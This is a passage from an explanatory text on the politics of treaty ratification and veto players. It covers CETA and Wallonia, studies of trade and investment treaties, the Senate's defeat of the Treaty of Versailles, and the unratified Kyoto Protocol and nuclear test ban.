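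European Union trade agreements can have many more veto players. When an agreement covers only matters that the member states have handed over to the EU, the EU's institutions can conclude it on their own. When it also covers matters the member states still control, it is a "mixed" agreement, and every member state must ratify it under its own constitution.

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada became a mixed agreement in 2016. Belgium's federal government could not even sign it without the consent of its regions. Wallonia, which has about 3.6 million people in a union that then had over 500 million, refused. Its parliament voted against CETA on 14 October, and its leaders objected mainly to the special tribunals for foreign investors and the risks for farmers. On 27 October, the Belgians reached a compromise among themselves that left CETA's text unchanged but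 added assurances, including a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the tribunals were lawful. The EU and Canada signed the agreement three days later.

Most of CETA has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017, though its investment tribunals have not. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020 and the French Senate did so in March 2024, when ten of the EU's 27 member states had still not ratified it. Neither government formally told the EU that it would never ratify, so the trade provisions stayed in effect. Because the tariff cuts already applied provisionally, a no vote did not by itself end them.

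Belgium's ratification rules have caused trouble for other agreements too. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, cite a report that Belgium was unlikely to ratify an investment treaty with Colombia. Trade unions opposed the treaty, and it needed approval from both federal chambers and three regional governments. Wallonia had influence over CETA out of proportion to its size because, like the upper house in the tariff example, it was the player whose position was furthest from the others'. Adding more parliaments makes it more likely that one of them will be that far from the rest.

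### Ratifiers whom nobody elected

Japan's constitution gave the military a role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Japan had an elected lower house and a cabinet drawn from a political party, but the armed forces came directly under the emperor. The treaty, signed that April, limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Japan, Britain and the United States. The navy's general staff wanted Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage to be 70 percent of the American total. The cabinet accepted about 60 percent, along with better ratios for smaller ships.

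Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the cabinet had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command, and he resigned in June. Over the summer, senior officers went along with the treaty on the understanding that the government would pay for other forces to make up the shortfall. The Privy Council, an unelected body that advised the emperor on treaties, held out until October, then recommended ratification. In November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. Japan ratified the treaty, but Hamaguchi's opponents had more ways to stop him than a parliamentary vote.

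Dictators face similar limits. Mansfield and colleagues note that a dictator often needs the army or the ruling party to stay in power and carry out policy, so these groups in effect ratify an agreement when they could block it and choose not to. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, treats every government as the agent of some domestic group and applies this to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2008. He concludes that changes in which groups mattered and what they would accept were crucial to the fate of several agreements. Outsiders find a dictatorship's ratifiers harder to identify than senators and rarely see a vote.

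### Do countries with more veto players make fewer agreements?

Mansfield and colleagues tested their model on preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for one another but not for everyone else. The data covered 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. Each of the 339,910 observations was a pair of countries in a particular year. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how various factors changed the odds that a pair would enter an agreement, which happened in about 0.7 percent of observations.

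They measured veto players with an index by the political scientist Witold Henisz. The index is 0 when the executive controls every effective branch of government. It rises towards 1 when there are branches outside the executive's control, and rises further when other parties control those branches. The average score was about 0.18 and the highest about 0.7. Raising one country's score from the average to the highest cut the predicted probability of an agreement by more than half, and doing so for both countries cut it by more than three-quarters. These estimates account for differences in trade, economic size, distance, alliances, military disputes and how democratic each country was.

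Controlling for democracy matters because democracy raises a country's odds of entering an agreement, while veto players lower them. Based on the published coefficients, moving from the most autocratic score to the most democratic one more than doubles the odds. Moving from no veto players to the highest observed score cuts them by about two-thirds, which more than cancels the gain. Simply comparing democracies with dictatorships could therefore miss the effect of veto players.

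Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, extended the data to 2005 and looked at ratification by each country separately. A country with few veto players (the 10th percentile) was about 35 percent more likely to ratify an agreement than one with many (the 90th percentile). This comparison is probably a better guide to ordinary differences between countries than the earlier figure, which compares the average with the most extreme case. Democracies were about 55 percent more likely to ratify than autocracies. Mansfield and Milner attribute this to pressure from voters, who may blame leaders for a bad economy unless a trade agreement makes it credible that the leaders are not simply serving special interests.

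Veto players also seem to affect how much countries promise. Mansfield and colleagues estimated larger effects than for trade agreements in general when they looked only at customs unions, common markets and economic unions, which require members to align more of their policies. In a later article, *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse 2008), they argue that veto players and regime type strongly affect which kind of arrangement a country joins.

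The general claim that more veto players mean fewer agreements of any kind has less support. A study of 99 democracies from 1975 to 2010 found no association between the number of veto players and how often a country concluded international agreements. Trade may be different because lower tariffs hurt identifiable groups, who can look for a party or chamber to defend them. Few people have a reason to veto an agreement on scientific exchanges. The study also left out dictatorships, so it compared countries that were more alike.

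Unlike in the tariff example, countries do not gain veto players one at a time while everyone else's preferences stay fixed. To test whether the result still held without that assumption, Mansfield and colleagues generated 500 imaginary countries, gave each between one and six veto players with random preferences, and paired them all. Cooperation still became less likely as the number of veto players rose, because a deal is possible only if the existing policy lies outside the range of everyone's ideal points. If the existing policy and all the ideal points are drawn independently from the same range, the chance of that is 2/(n + 1), where n is the total number of veto players in the pair. It falls from 67 percent with two players to 40 percent with four and 15 percent with twelve.

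But independent draws are the assumption most favourable to the theory. Parties in a coalition choose each other partly because they agree, and a new player who shares an old one's views doesn't widen the range. Henisz's index partly accounts for this by considering party control. But it counts constitutional branches of government, so it would largely miss a ruling party's inner circle or a restless army, which may act as ratifiers even in a dictatorship that scores zero.

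### Signed but not in force

None of these results shows how often legislatures reject agreements. A country may have few trade agreements because its parliament voted them down, or because its government never opened talks. Investment treaties allow a closer look at what happens after signature.

Investment treaties protect one country's companies when they invest in another, and governments have signed thousands of them. According to Haftel and Thompson, both countries ratify about half of these treaties within two years. But at the end of 2005, a quarter of all signed investment treaties, more than 600, were not in force. All 15 of Japan's were in force, as were 56 of Hungary's 58, but more than a third of Russia's 71 were not. Brazil had signed 14 in the mid-to-late 1990s and ratified none.

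Haftel and Thompson used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given that it has not happened yet. The method can include treaties still unratified at the end of the study period, whose total delay is unknown. The data set for their 2013 version contains 2,595 treaties signed from 1959 onwards. In the 2011 version, they found that more demanding legal requirements for ratification delayed it, but broader political constraints on the executive did so only under some conditions. Ratification was faster when political systems were open and predictable, and when governments were better able to spot obstacles to it.

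A government with many veto players may still ratify promptly if everyone knows in advance what those players will accept. This fits Iida's model, in which ratification fails only when the negotiator is unsure about his own legislature. This predictability also explains why an open democracy with several formal approval steps can be a safer partner than a country whose leader appears to decide alone.

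Most delayed treaties can still take effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, agreed in 1997, did not take effect until 2005 because the necessary ratifications came slowly. For investors, though, a long delay can have much the same effect as a rejection, because they cannot use a treaty's dispute procedures until both countries have ratified it. In *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson report that governments signed investment treaties at a faster rate after the Cold War but took longer on average to ratify them. They warn that the large number of unratified treaties may make governments less willing to sign new ones.

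### Why legislatures seldom vote an agreement down

By its own count, the US Senate approved more than 1,500 treaties in its first two hundred years and rejected 21. Presidents withdrew at least 85 more because the Senate never took a final vote. The Senate therefore rejected a little over 1 percent of these treaties, and presidents withdrew about 5 percent. The Senate still rejects treaties. In December 2012, a convention on the rights of people with disabilities won 61 votes to 38, five short of the number it needed. The approval count slightly overstates how many treaties succeeded, since it includes some that never took effect because the president or the other country would not accept the Senate's conditions.

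The Senate may be hard to satisfy even though it rarely defeats treaties. A president might want to conclude 100 treaties, 40 of which the Senate would reject. If he foresees 38 of those rejections and never negotiates those treaties, he sends the Senate the other 62 and it defeats two. The recorded rate of rejection is about 3 percent, although the Senate has prevented 40 percent of the treaties he wanted. If he foresaw all 40 rejections, the recorded rate would fall to zero, but the Senate would still have prevented the same 40 treaties.

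Negotiators do anticipate ratification problems. A State Department official told Haftel and Thompson that the United States hesitates to begin investment talks with countries that "might not be able to follow through". A partner's failure to ratify usually surprises the American negotiators. European governments consulted widely at home before concluding the EU's Amsterdam Treaty in the 1990s, to avoid trouble later. Canadian prime ministers often seek broad support for treaties even where the law does not require it. US presidents can also change what they ask for, or choose an executive agreement if a treaty looks likely to fail.

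A treaty can also stall for reasons that have little to do with opposition to it. Kelley and Pevehouse argue in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that considering a treaty takes resources the president and senators could use for other things. Senate floor time is scarce, and a president may prefer to use his influence to pass a budget or confirm a judge. Of 76 treaties open to all countries and concluded between 1990 and 2005, the United States had ratified only 34 by the early 2010s. Counting only lost votes would miss nearly all of the others, but blaming veto players for every delay would overstate their effect, because some of those treaties might well have passed if anyone had brought them to a vote.

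Studying famous defeats introduces a different bias. Historians write about treaties that failed in public after a long struggle, such as the Treaty of Versailles, the best known of the 21 that the Senate voted down. Hardly anyone writes about a tax treaty that the Senate approved quickly. Famous defeats can show in detail how an agreement fails, but they are a poor guide to how likely the next one is to fail.

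## Why did the US Senate reject the Treaty of Versailles?

The Treaty of Versailles set the terms of peace between Germany and the Allies after the First World War. Its opening part, the Covenant, created the League of Nations, an organisation meant to prevent another such war. President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the treaty in person in Paris and signed it on 28 June 1919. The Senate voted four times on the treaty, with and without conditions, but it never won the two-thirds majority it needed.

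Wilson was already weak at home when the peace talks began. In October 1918 he had asked voters for a Democratic Congress, but they elected a Republican one. The Republican majority in the new Senate was only 49 to 47, but it made Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, whom Wilson detested, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Wilson took no senator with him to Paris.

### A warning before the treaty was finished

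In February 1919 Wilson came home briefly with a draft of the Covenant and invited members of the two congressional foreign affairs committees to dinner. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, Lodge later wrote that the president answered questions for two hours and "told us nothing". Soon after midnight on 4 March, Lodge read the Senate a statement, now known as the round robin, which opposed the League in its proposed form and called for peace with Germany first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* reports 39 signatures. In a Senate of 96, 33 votes could block a treaty, so Wilson knew almost four months before he signed that the draft could not pass.

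Wilson went back to Paris and obtained changes. The revised Covenant of 28 April allowed a member to leave on two years' notice and placed domestic matters, such as immigration, outside the League's authority. It also recognised the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European interference in the Americas. William Howard Taft, a Republican former president who supported the League, had recommended such changes. But Wilson had to ask other governments to reopen a text they had already accepted, which gave them a chance to press their own demands.

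Wilson also tied the Covenant so closely to the peace terms that senators would have to accept both or neither. A vote against the League would leave the country formally at war with Germany. In Putnam's terms, Wilson was trying to widen the win-set by making the lack of an agreement worse. But a dispute over one article of the Covenant could now hold up the whole peace.

### Article X and the Lodge reservations

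Under Article X, League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. On 19 August Wilson told the Foreign Relations Committee that this was a moral obligation, not a legal one, and that Congress would stay free to decide whether to fight. He then weakened the reassurance by adding that a moral obligation was more binding than a legal one.

Lodge, quoted in Macmillan's history textbook, asked whether Americans were willing "to have the youth of America ordered to war" by an international body. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) identifies national sovereignty as the core issue of the fight. But the treaty's critics wanted different things. Asle Gronna of North Dakota, perhaps the most left-wing senator of 1919 according to Johnson's *Progressivism and the Law, II*, thought that the League infringed the powers of Congress. Many Irish-Americans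 believed that Article X would oblige the United States to help Britain keep Ireland. Some people thought the peace was too harsh on Germany and others thought it was too lenient, so, as Putnam points out, heavier reparations would have gained Wilson some votes and lost him others.

The committee first proposed 45 amendments to the treaty's text. These would have sent the whole settlement back to Paris, and moderate Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat them. Lodge then turned to fourteen reservations, which left the text unchanged. The one on Article X said that the United States had no obligation to defend another country unless Congress approved it in that particular case. Another let Congress take the United States out of the League without the president's signature, and a third withheld consent to Japan's takeover of German rights in the Chinese province of Shandong. Under Lodge's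 resolution (Lodge 1919, *The Senate and the League of Nations*), ratification would not take effect until at least three of the four main Allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) had accepted the reservations in writing.

Wilson left Washington in early September to appeal to the public and gave about forty speeches in three weeks. Putnam interprets the tour as an attempt to win ratification by drawing more people into the contest. It was a slow way to pressure senators, two-thirds of whom would not face the voters until 1922 or later. Wilson collapsed after speaking at Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September and had a severe stroke a week later. For months afterwards, his wife and his doctor controlled who could see him.

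### The blocs and the votes

Historians usually divide the Senate into four groups. Their counts differ, because some senators moved between groups or disguised their views.

| Bloc | Approximate size | Treaty as signed | Treaty with Lodge's reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who supported Wilson | 40 to 43 | for | against in November, nearly half for in March |
| Mild reservationists, nearly all Republicans | 12 | mostly against | for |
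| Strong reservationists, led by Lodge | 20 to 25 | against | for |
| Irreconcilables, mostly Republicans | 12 to 18 | against | against |

The irreconcilables opposed joining the League on any terms, whether Wilson's or Lodge's. One of them, William Borah of Idaho, argued that rejecting the treaty would free the United States from every legal or moral obligation to take part in European affairs, in a statement reprinted in Sunday Magazine's *If the Treaty is Rejected*.

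On 18 November Wilson wrote to the Democratic senators asking them to vote against Lodge's resolution, which he said would nullify the treaty. The Senate voted the next day. The table shows how many votes each version needed, based on the number of senators who voted.

| Date | Version | For | Against | Needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
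| 19 November 1919 | The same, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 | 21 |
| 19 November 1919 | As signed | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

*The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch, 1920) gives the totals for every vote except the second. The total for that vote comes from a newspaper report of the time, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*. In the first vote, 42 Democrats and 13 Republicans defeated Lodge's version. In the third, only one Republican, Porter McCumber of North Dakota, voted for the treaty as signed.

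The result shocked many of the treaty's supporters, and the Senate took up the treaty again. In January 1920, Lodge and a few senators from both parties nearly agreed on a softer reservation about Article X. The irreconcilables found out and threatened to break with Lodge as party leader, and he backed away. The March resolution was easier on the Allies because their silence would now count as acceptance, but it was harder on Britain because the Senate had added a fifteenth reservation in sympathy with Irish self-government.

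By then many Democrats had given up on the treaty as signed, and Finch notes that nobody offered it for a vote in March. The reservation on Article X, the condition Wilson most disliked, passed by 56 to 26, a majority of more than two-thirds (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). On the whole treaty, 28 Republicans and 21 Democrats voted yes, while 12 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted no (Hokitika Guardian, *Ratification Defeated*, 1920).

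### Which version could have passed?

The treaty as signed was outside the American win-set, the range of agreements the Senate would ratify. Even if all the mild reservationists had joined the 38 senators who voted for it in November, it would have had about 50 votes, short of the 61 it needed. Wilson would also have had to win over much of Lodge's group, who wanted stronger protection against Article X than he would give.

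The version with reservations came much closer to passing, failing in March by seven votes. Nearly all of the 23 Democrats who voted against it had favoured joining the League on Wilson's terms. If seven of them had changed sides, it would have passed. The twelve Republican irreconcilables and the two or three Democrats who shared their views were too few to block it by themselves.

On 19 November at least 72 of the 96 senators, or three-quarters, voted for the treaty either with or without the reservations. Both versions failed because most Republicans would not accept the treaty without the reservations and most Democrats would not accept it with them. The defeat therefore cannot be explained by a win-set too small for any deal.

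In *The supermajority core of the US Senate and the failure to join*, Jeong (2017) found that the isolationists did not have enough influence to block ratification and that Wilson's unwillingness to compromise was critical. The study used all 157 Senate votes on the treaty to place the senators, the treaty and the status quo on the same scale, then estimate what a two-thirds majority could have accepted. This method assumes that senators voted as they believed, but many Democrats followed Wilson's instructions instead. If those Democrats really preferred a treaty with reservations to no treaty, there was even more room for a deal than their votes suggest.

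### Wilson's own veto

Putnam uses Versailles to show that a chief negotiator has a veto of his own. Drawing on a 1945 book by the historian Thomas Bailey, he writes that perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate favoured the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain, France and the other main signatories would have accepted them. When the French ambassador raised the subject, Wilson replied, "I shall consent to nothing." In Putnam's view, Wilson himself vetoed a package that both sides could have ratified.

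The figure for the Senate fits the votes, but the figure for the public is much less certain because nobody carried out scientific opinion polls in 1919. In April of that year the *Literary Digest* surveyed 1,377 newspaper editors and found 718 in favour of the League, 478 in favour with conditions and 181 against. This result is consistent with the figure for the public, but editors' views may have differed from those of the electorate.

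The claim about the Allies is plausible but untested, because no government ever had to give a formal answer. In January 1920 Viscount Grey, who had just been in Washington as Britain's special ambassador, wrote to *The Times* that American membership with reservations would be better than no American membership. He was giving his own opinion and could not commit the British cabinet. Japan had good reason to reject the reservation on Shandong, but it could not have blocked ratification alone, because the November terms required only three of the four powers to accept.

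Besides persuading Democrats, Wilson could refuse to ratify a treaty that the Senate had approved. Gilbert Hitchcock, who led the Democrats in the fight, saw Wilson in November and reported that the president would shelve a treaty with Lodge's reservations. Seven more votes in March would therefore have sent the treaty back to Wilson, who had already refused to complete it. Some senators may have found it easier to vote yes because they expected him not to ratify it.

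Wilson opposed Lodge's treaty because he thought he could still get a better one, like a legislator who votes down a tolerable deal. In January 1920 he proposed to make that year's presidential election a "great and solemn referendum" on the League. The Republican candidate, Warren Harding, won about 60 percent of the vote, which ended any chance of the treaty Wilson wanted. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of Article X, because Harding had been vague about the League and voters had many other grievances.

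### What did Lodge want?

Lodge may have intended his reservations to make Wilson reject the treaty, even though Wilson could have accepted them. According to Brookings, Lodge began his campaign to defeat the Covenant four days after Wilson's return in February 1919, months before there was a final text. As chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Lodge filled it with critics of the League and spent two weeks reading the treaty aloud. He designed reservations that most Republicans could support and that Wilson was likely to find insulting. Several only restated constitutional requirements, such as congressional approval of spending.

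If Lodge was bluffing, Wilson would have exposed him by accepting his reservations. The loyal Democrats and mild reservationists had about 55 votes together, so with all 96 senators voting they would have needed nine more from Lodge's group to reach two-thirds. To defeat the treaty, Lodge would have had to persuade about seventeen strong reservationists to join the irreconcilables and vote against conditions they had just written. They could have done that, but it would have been hard to explain to their voters.

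The March vote is some evidence that not all of Lodge's group wanted the treaty defeated. Nearly half the Democrats defied Wilson and voted yes that day, and nobody could be sure that seven more would not join them and pass the treaty. The 28 Republicans still voted yes, although a senator who only wanted to kill the treaty would have been safer voting no.

Putnam suggests that Lodge was holding out for better terms. This explains Lodge's reservations well, but it fits less well with his decision in January 1920 to abandon a compromise because the irreconcilables threatened to split the party. He seems to have wanted a united Republican party most of all, and he could have that if the treaty passed with his reservations or if it failed and Wilson took the blame.

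### Illness and misjudgement

The Wilson Center lists several explanations others have offered for Wilson's refusal to compromise, including declining health, hatred of Lodge and the Senate, and pride in having written the Covenant. The historian John Milton Cooper gives great weight to Wilson's stroke, which he thinks damaged the president's judgement when compromise was most needed. A hostile article in the Claremont Review of Books treats Cooper's biography as part of the standard account, in which Wilson's self-righteousness lost a great opportunity.

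Wilson was a little more flexible before the stroke than after it. Before he left on his tour, he secretly gave Hitchcock four reservations of his own that Democrats could offer if they had to. These set out how the United States understood the treaty, including Article X, but did not make US ratification depend on the Allies' consent. After the stroke, Wilson saw few people who might have told him how the votes stood, and he rejected compromises that several of his supporters urged.

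But Wilson was stubborn before he fell ill. In Macmillan's account, he made his remark to the French ambassador before the tour. Years earlier, as a university president, he had argued in lectures that a US president who guides diplomacy largely determines which treaties the country must make, because the Senate will find it hard to refuse them. He acted on the same belief when he tied the Covenant to the peace treaty. Illness probably made him less likely to change his mind, but he had already misjudged the Senate.

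Of these explanations, Wilson's refusal best accounts for the votes. It was the only obstacle whose removal alone would probably have secured ratification, if Lodge's group had kept its word. Lodge made acceptance as unpleasant for Wilson as he could. The two-thirds rule gave Lodge the power to do this, because under a simple-majority rule the March resolution would have passed by fourteen votes.

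### A separate peace and a lapsed guarantee

When the League's council first met in Paris in January 1920, the organisers left one seat at the main table empty for Wilson, according to Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight*. The United States never joined the League. It remained formally at war with Germany until July 1921, when Harding signed a congressional resolution ending the war. That August, the two countries signed a separate treaty in Berlin, which the Senate approved by 66 votes to 20. The treaty gave the United States the rights it would have had under the Treaty of Versailles, without membership of the League.

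The threat of having no peace was weaker than Wilson supposed. On the day of the November votes, Lodge introduced a resolution to declare the war over. Wilson vetoed a similar measure in May 1920, but he could delay a separate peace only while he was in office.

France lost much more. At the peace conference, Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau had wanted to separate the Rhineland, which bordered France and Belgium, from Germany. He gave this up in return for two treaties, signed on the same day as the Treaty of Versailles, in which Britain and the United States promised to come to France's aid at once if Germany attacked it without provocation. The British promise would take effect only when the United States ratified its own.

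Parliament approved Britain's guarantee treaty with France within weeks, and nobody voted against it. In Washington, the Foreign Relations Committee never sent the American treaty to the full Senate for a vote, although Lodge was more sympathetic to a specific promise to France than to Article X. The British guarantee lapsed along with the American one.

Clemenceau had foreseen that the Senate might not ratify what he and Wilson had agreed, so he insisted that the Treaty of Versailles let the Allies keep their troops in the Rhineland beyond the planned fifteen years if they judged the guarantees against German aggression insufficient. But France could not extend the occupation without the other Allies' agreement. The last occupying troops left in 1930, five years early.

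## Why did the United States sign the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban but never ratify them?

Under President Bill Clinton, the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. In November 1998 it signed the Kyoto Protocol, under which industrialised countries would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 and never voted on Kyoto, and the United States has ratified neither.

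### The Senate states its terms before Kyoto

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution introduced by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Senators opposed signing any climate agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period, and any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

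The Byrd-Hagel resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate" and had no legal force. But 65 senators sponsored it, nearly twice the number needed to block a treaty. Some of them often supported international agreements. The sponsors included Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who distrusted most arms control treaties, and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, who later led the campaign for a vote on the test ban.

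The developing-country condition was fairly modest as written. The senators asked for commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, not equal cuts, so China or India might have met it by promising slower growth in emissions. But it contradicted the basis of the talks, the Berlin Mandate of April 1995, in which governments, including the Clinton administration, had agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments in this round. The senators thought this exemption would make the agreement ineffective, because they expected developing countries to emit more than industrialised ones as early as 2015.

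According to the Schelling conjecture, the resolution should have helped the American negotiators, who could truthfully say that the Senate would reject a treaty without China and India. But developing countries already had their exemption in writing and had little reason to give it up. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, the chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, told a group of senators before the conference that a treaty signed in Kyoto was very unlikely to include developing countries.

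Clinton responded with a looser condition. On 22 October 1997, according to a Wisconsin Legislature resolution that quotes him, he promised that the United States would accept no binding obligations in Kyoto unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate". That could mean almost anything from a binding limit to a research project. Some senators said that Clinton's condition satisfied Byrd-Hagel. Another disagreed the next day in a speech in the Congressional Record, because the Senate had asked for scheduled commitments.

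Wilson took no senators to Paris, whereas *Global Climate Change* (Byrd, 1998) names six who worked at the Kyoto talks, including Hagel. Their presence kept the Senate informed but did not change what developing countries would accept.

The protocol adopted on 11 December 1997 did not meet the developing-country condition. Industrialised countries promised to bring their emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level on average between 2008 and 2012, with an American target of 7 percent below. Developing countries took on no new limits. Negotiators even dropped a draft article that would have let developing countries accept limits voluntarily, after China, India and others objected.

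It was less clear whether the protocol would cause serious economic harm. In 1998 Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a permit to emit a ton of carbon would cost $14 to $23, assuming that American companies could buy cheap reductions abroad, including in developing countries. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, estimated $67 to $348, depending on how much of the reduction had to happen at home. A senator who doubted that the foreign permits would be available could reasonably believe that the protocol failed both conditions.

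### Why Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it

The senators had advised against even signing the protocol, but the Clinton administration signed it on 12 November 1998. It argued that signing would give the United States more influence over the rules for trading emission permits, which governments were negotiating in Buenos Aires that week. It also hoped to encourage developing countries to accept emission limits, as Argentina had just offered to do.

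Signing the Kyoto Protocol committed the United States to little. Vice President Al Gore pointed out that the protocol would bind the country only if the Senate approved it, and said the administration would not submit it to the Senate until key developing countries took part.

If Clinton had submitted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it. Holding it back let him keep negotiating and let other governments hope that a later Senate would approve it. It also let those governments keep designing the rules partly to suit a country that was unlikely to join.

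In March 2001, George W. Bush wrote to Hagel, Helms and two other senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world and would seriously harm the economy, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* attributes the failure to ratify Kyoto to its violation of Byrd-Hagel. This is a good explanation for the Clinton years, when the president wanted the treaty but could not have found 67 votes. Under Bush, the president's refusal to submit the protocol would have been enough to stop it even if the Senate had supported it.

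### How Russia gained the power to stop Kyoto

Kyoto could take effect without the United States. It needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent, Russia 17.4 percent, Japan 8.5 percent and Australia 2.1 percent. The table shows the share the protocol would reach if some of these four countries stayed out and all the other industrialised countries ratified.

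| Countries that stay out | Highest possible share (%) | Can the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6 | yes |
| United States | 63.9 | yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4 | yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3 | no |
| United States and Russia | 46.5 | no |

While the United States might still join, no other country could block the protocol alone. After the United States withdrew, the other countries needed 55 of the remaining 63.9 percentage points, so Russia could then block the protocol alone. Japan gained nearly the same power when Australia also refused to ratify, but Japan ratified in June 2002.

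Russia benefited from its position. At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for managing its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tons of carbon a year. By the end of 2003, the countries that had ratified accounted for only about 44 percent of the 1990 emissions, and Russia had still not decided. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the EU had met Russia halfway and that this would help the protocol. Russia ratified it in November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

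This sequence suggests a trade, though Russia had other reasons to join. Its economy had shrunk so much since 1990 that it could meet its target easily and would have spare permits to sell. But the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, so its withdrawal made the protocol less valuable to Russia. The withdrawal also gave Russia the power to keep the protocol from taking effect.

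### How the test ban came to a vote

Clinton signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and sent it to the Senate a year later. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) reports that Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take up the test ban until Clinton also submitted the Kyoto Protocol and changes to a 1972 treaty on missile defences. Clinton would not send the Senate a climate treaty that was sure to lose, so the test ban stayed in committee for two years.

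Daryl Kimball, who campaigned for the test ban, criticizes both the White House and the Republicans. In July 1999, he writes, all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings. In September, Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's routine business until it considered the treaty. Later that month, White House officials and Democratic leaders discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, might respond by calling a vote at short notice. They thought it unlikely and kept up the pressure.

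They did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, had been quietly collecting votes against the treaty since the spring. The treaty needed 67 votes, so 34 senators could block it. By the end of September, 42 of the 55 Republicans had promised to vote no.

Lott then offered the Democrats ten hours of debate and a vote within days. On 1 October, against the advice of some White House staff, they agreed to fourteen hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October. The Democrats had demanded a vote all summer, so refusing one would have been embarrassing. They also feared that the treaty would otherwise stay in committee until at least mid-2001. Some hoped that Republican senators would not dare to reject it, because a poll that June had found that 82 percent of the public, including 80 percent of Republicans, supported it.

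Within a few days, senators in both parties could see that the treaty would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement on 11 October, and 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking to wait until the next Congress. But the Senate had set the timetable by unanimous consent, so a single senator could block a change. Some opponents demanded that Clinton promise in writing not to press for approval again during his presidency, and he refused.

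The supporters had one more chance on 13 October, when Lott needed a simple majority to bring the Senate back to the treaty. His motion would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay had joined the Democrats. None did, because they saw the motion as a test of their leader's authority, and it passed 55 to 45.

That evening the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, as Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* records. Four Republicans voted for it and no Democrat voted against it. Byrd, who objected to the rushed procedure, voted "present".

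### Could anyone detect cheating, and would old weapons still work?

Opponents of the test ban argued that other countries could secretly carry out small tests. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material. Supporters conceded that very small explosions might go undetected, but argued that a country would learn little from them. They added that the treaty would give the United States data from places it could not otherwise monitor and the right to request on-site inspections.

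The other dispute was about whether American weapons would remain reliable. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and was spending about $4.5 billion a year on computer simulations and component tests. Six former Republican secretaries of defence wrote that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without nuclear tests. The heads of the three weapons laboratories had supported the treaty in 1998, but they sounded more doubtful when they testified in October 1999. According to Kimball, they also told the senators they were confident they could maintain the arsenal without testing. These statements could be consistent, since the directors may have been confident about the next few years but unsure about a permanent ban.

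In 2002, experts at the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, addressed both disputes. They concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary work. They also found that, once the monitoring network was complete, a country could not be confident of hiding an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even if it muffled the blast in an underground cavity. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT.

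In 2012 a second panel again found that the existing weapons did not require testing. It also found that monitoring had improved considerably. The panel thought Russia or China might hide very small tests, but that either country would probably need several larger, detectable explosions to develop a new kind of strategic weapon that went beyond its experience from past tests.

The network had already detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton, in 2006. Two years earlier, its data had reportedly helped establish that a large explosion in North Korea's mountains was not nuclear, according to the Arms Control Association.

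These findings favour the treaty's supporters on reliability, although senators did not have them in 1999. The dispute over verification is harder to settle, because both sides agreed that small tests could escape detection but disagreed about how much that mattered.

### Merits, party, timetable or preparation?

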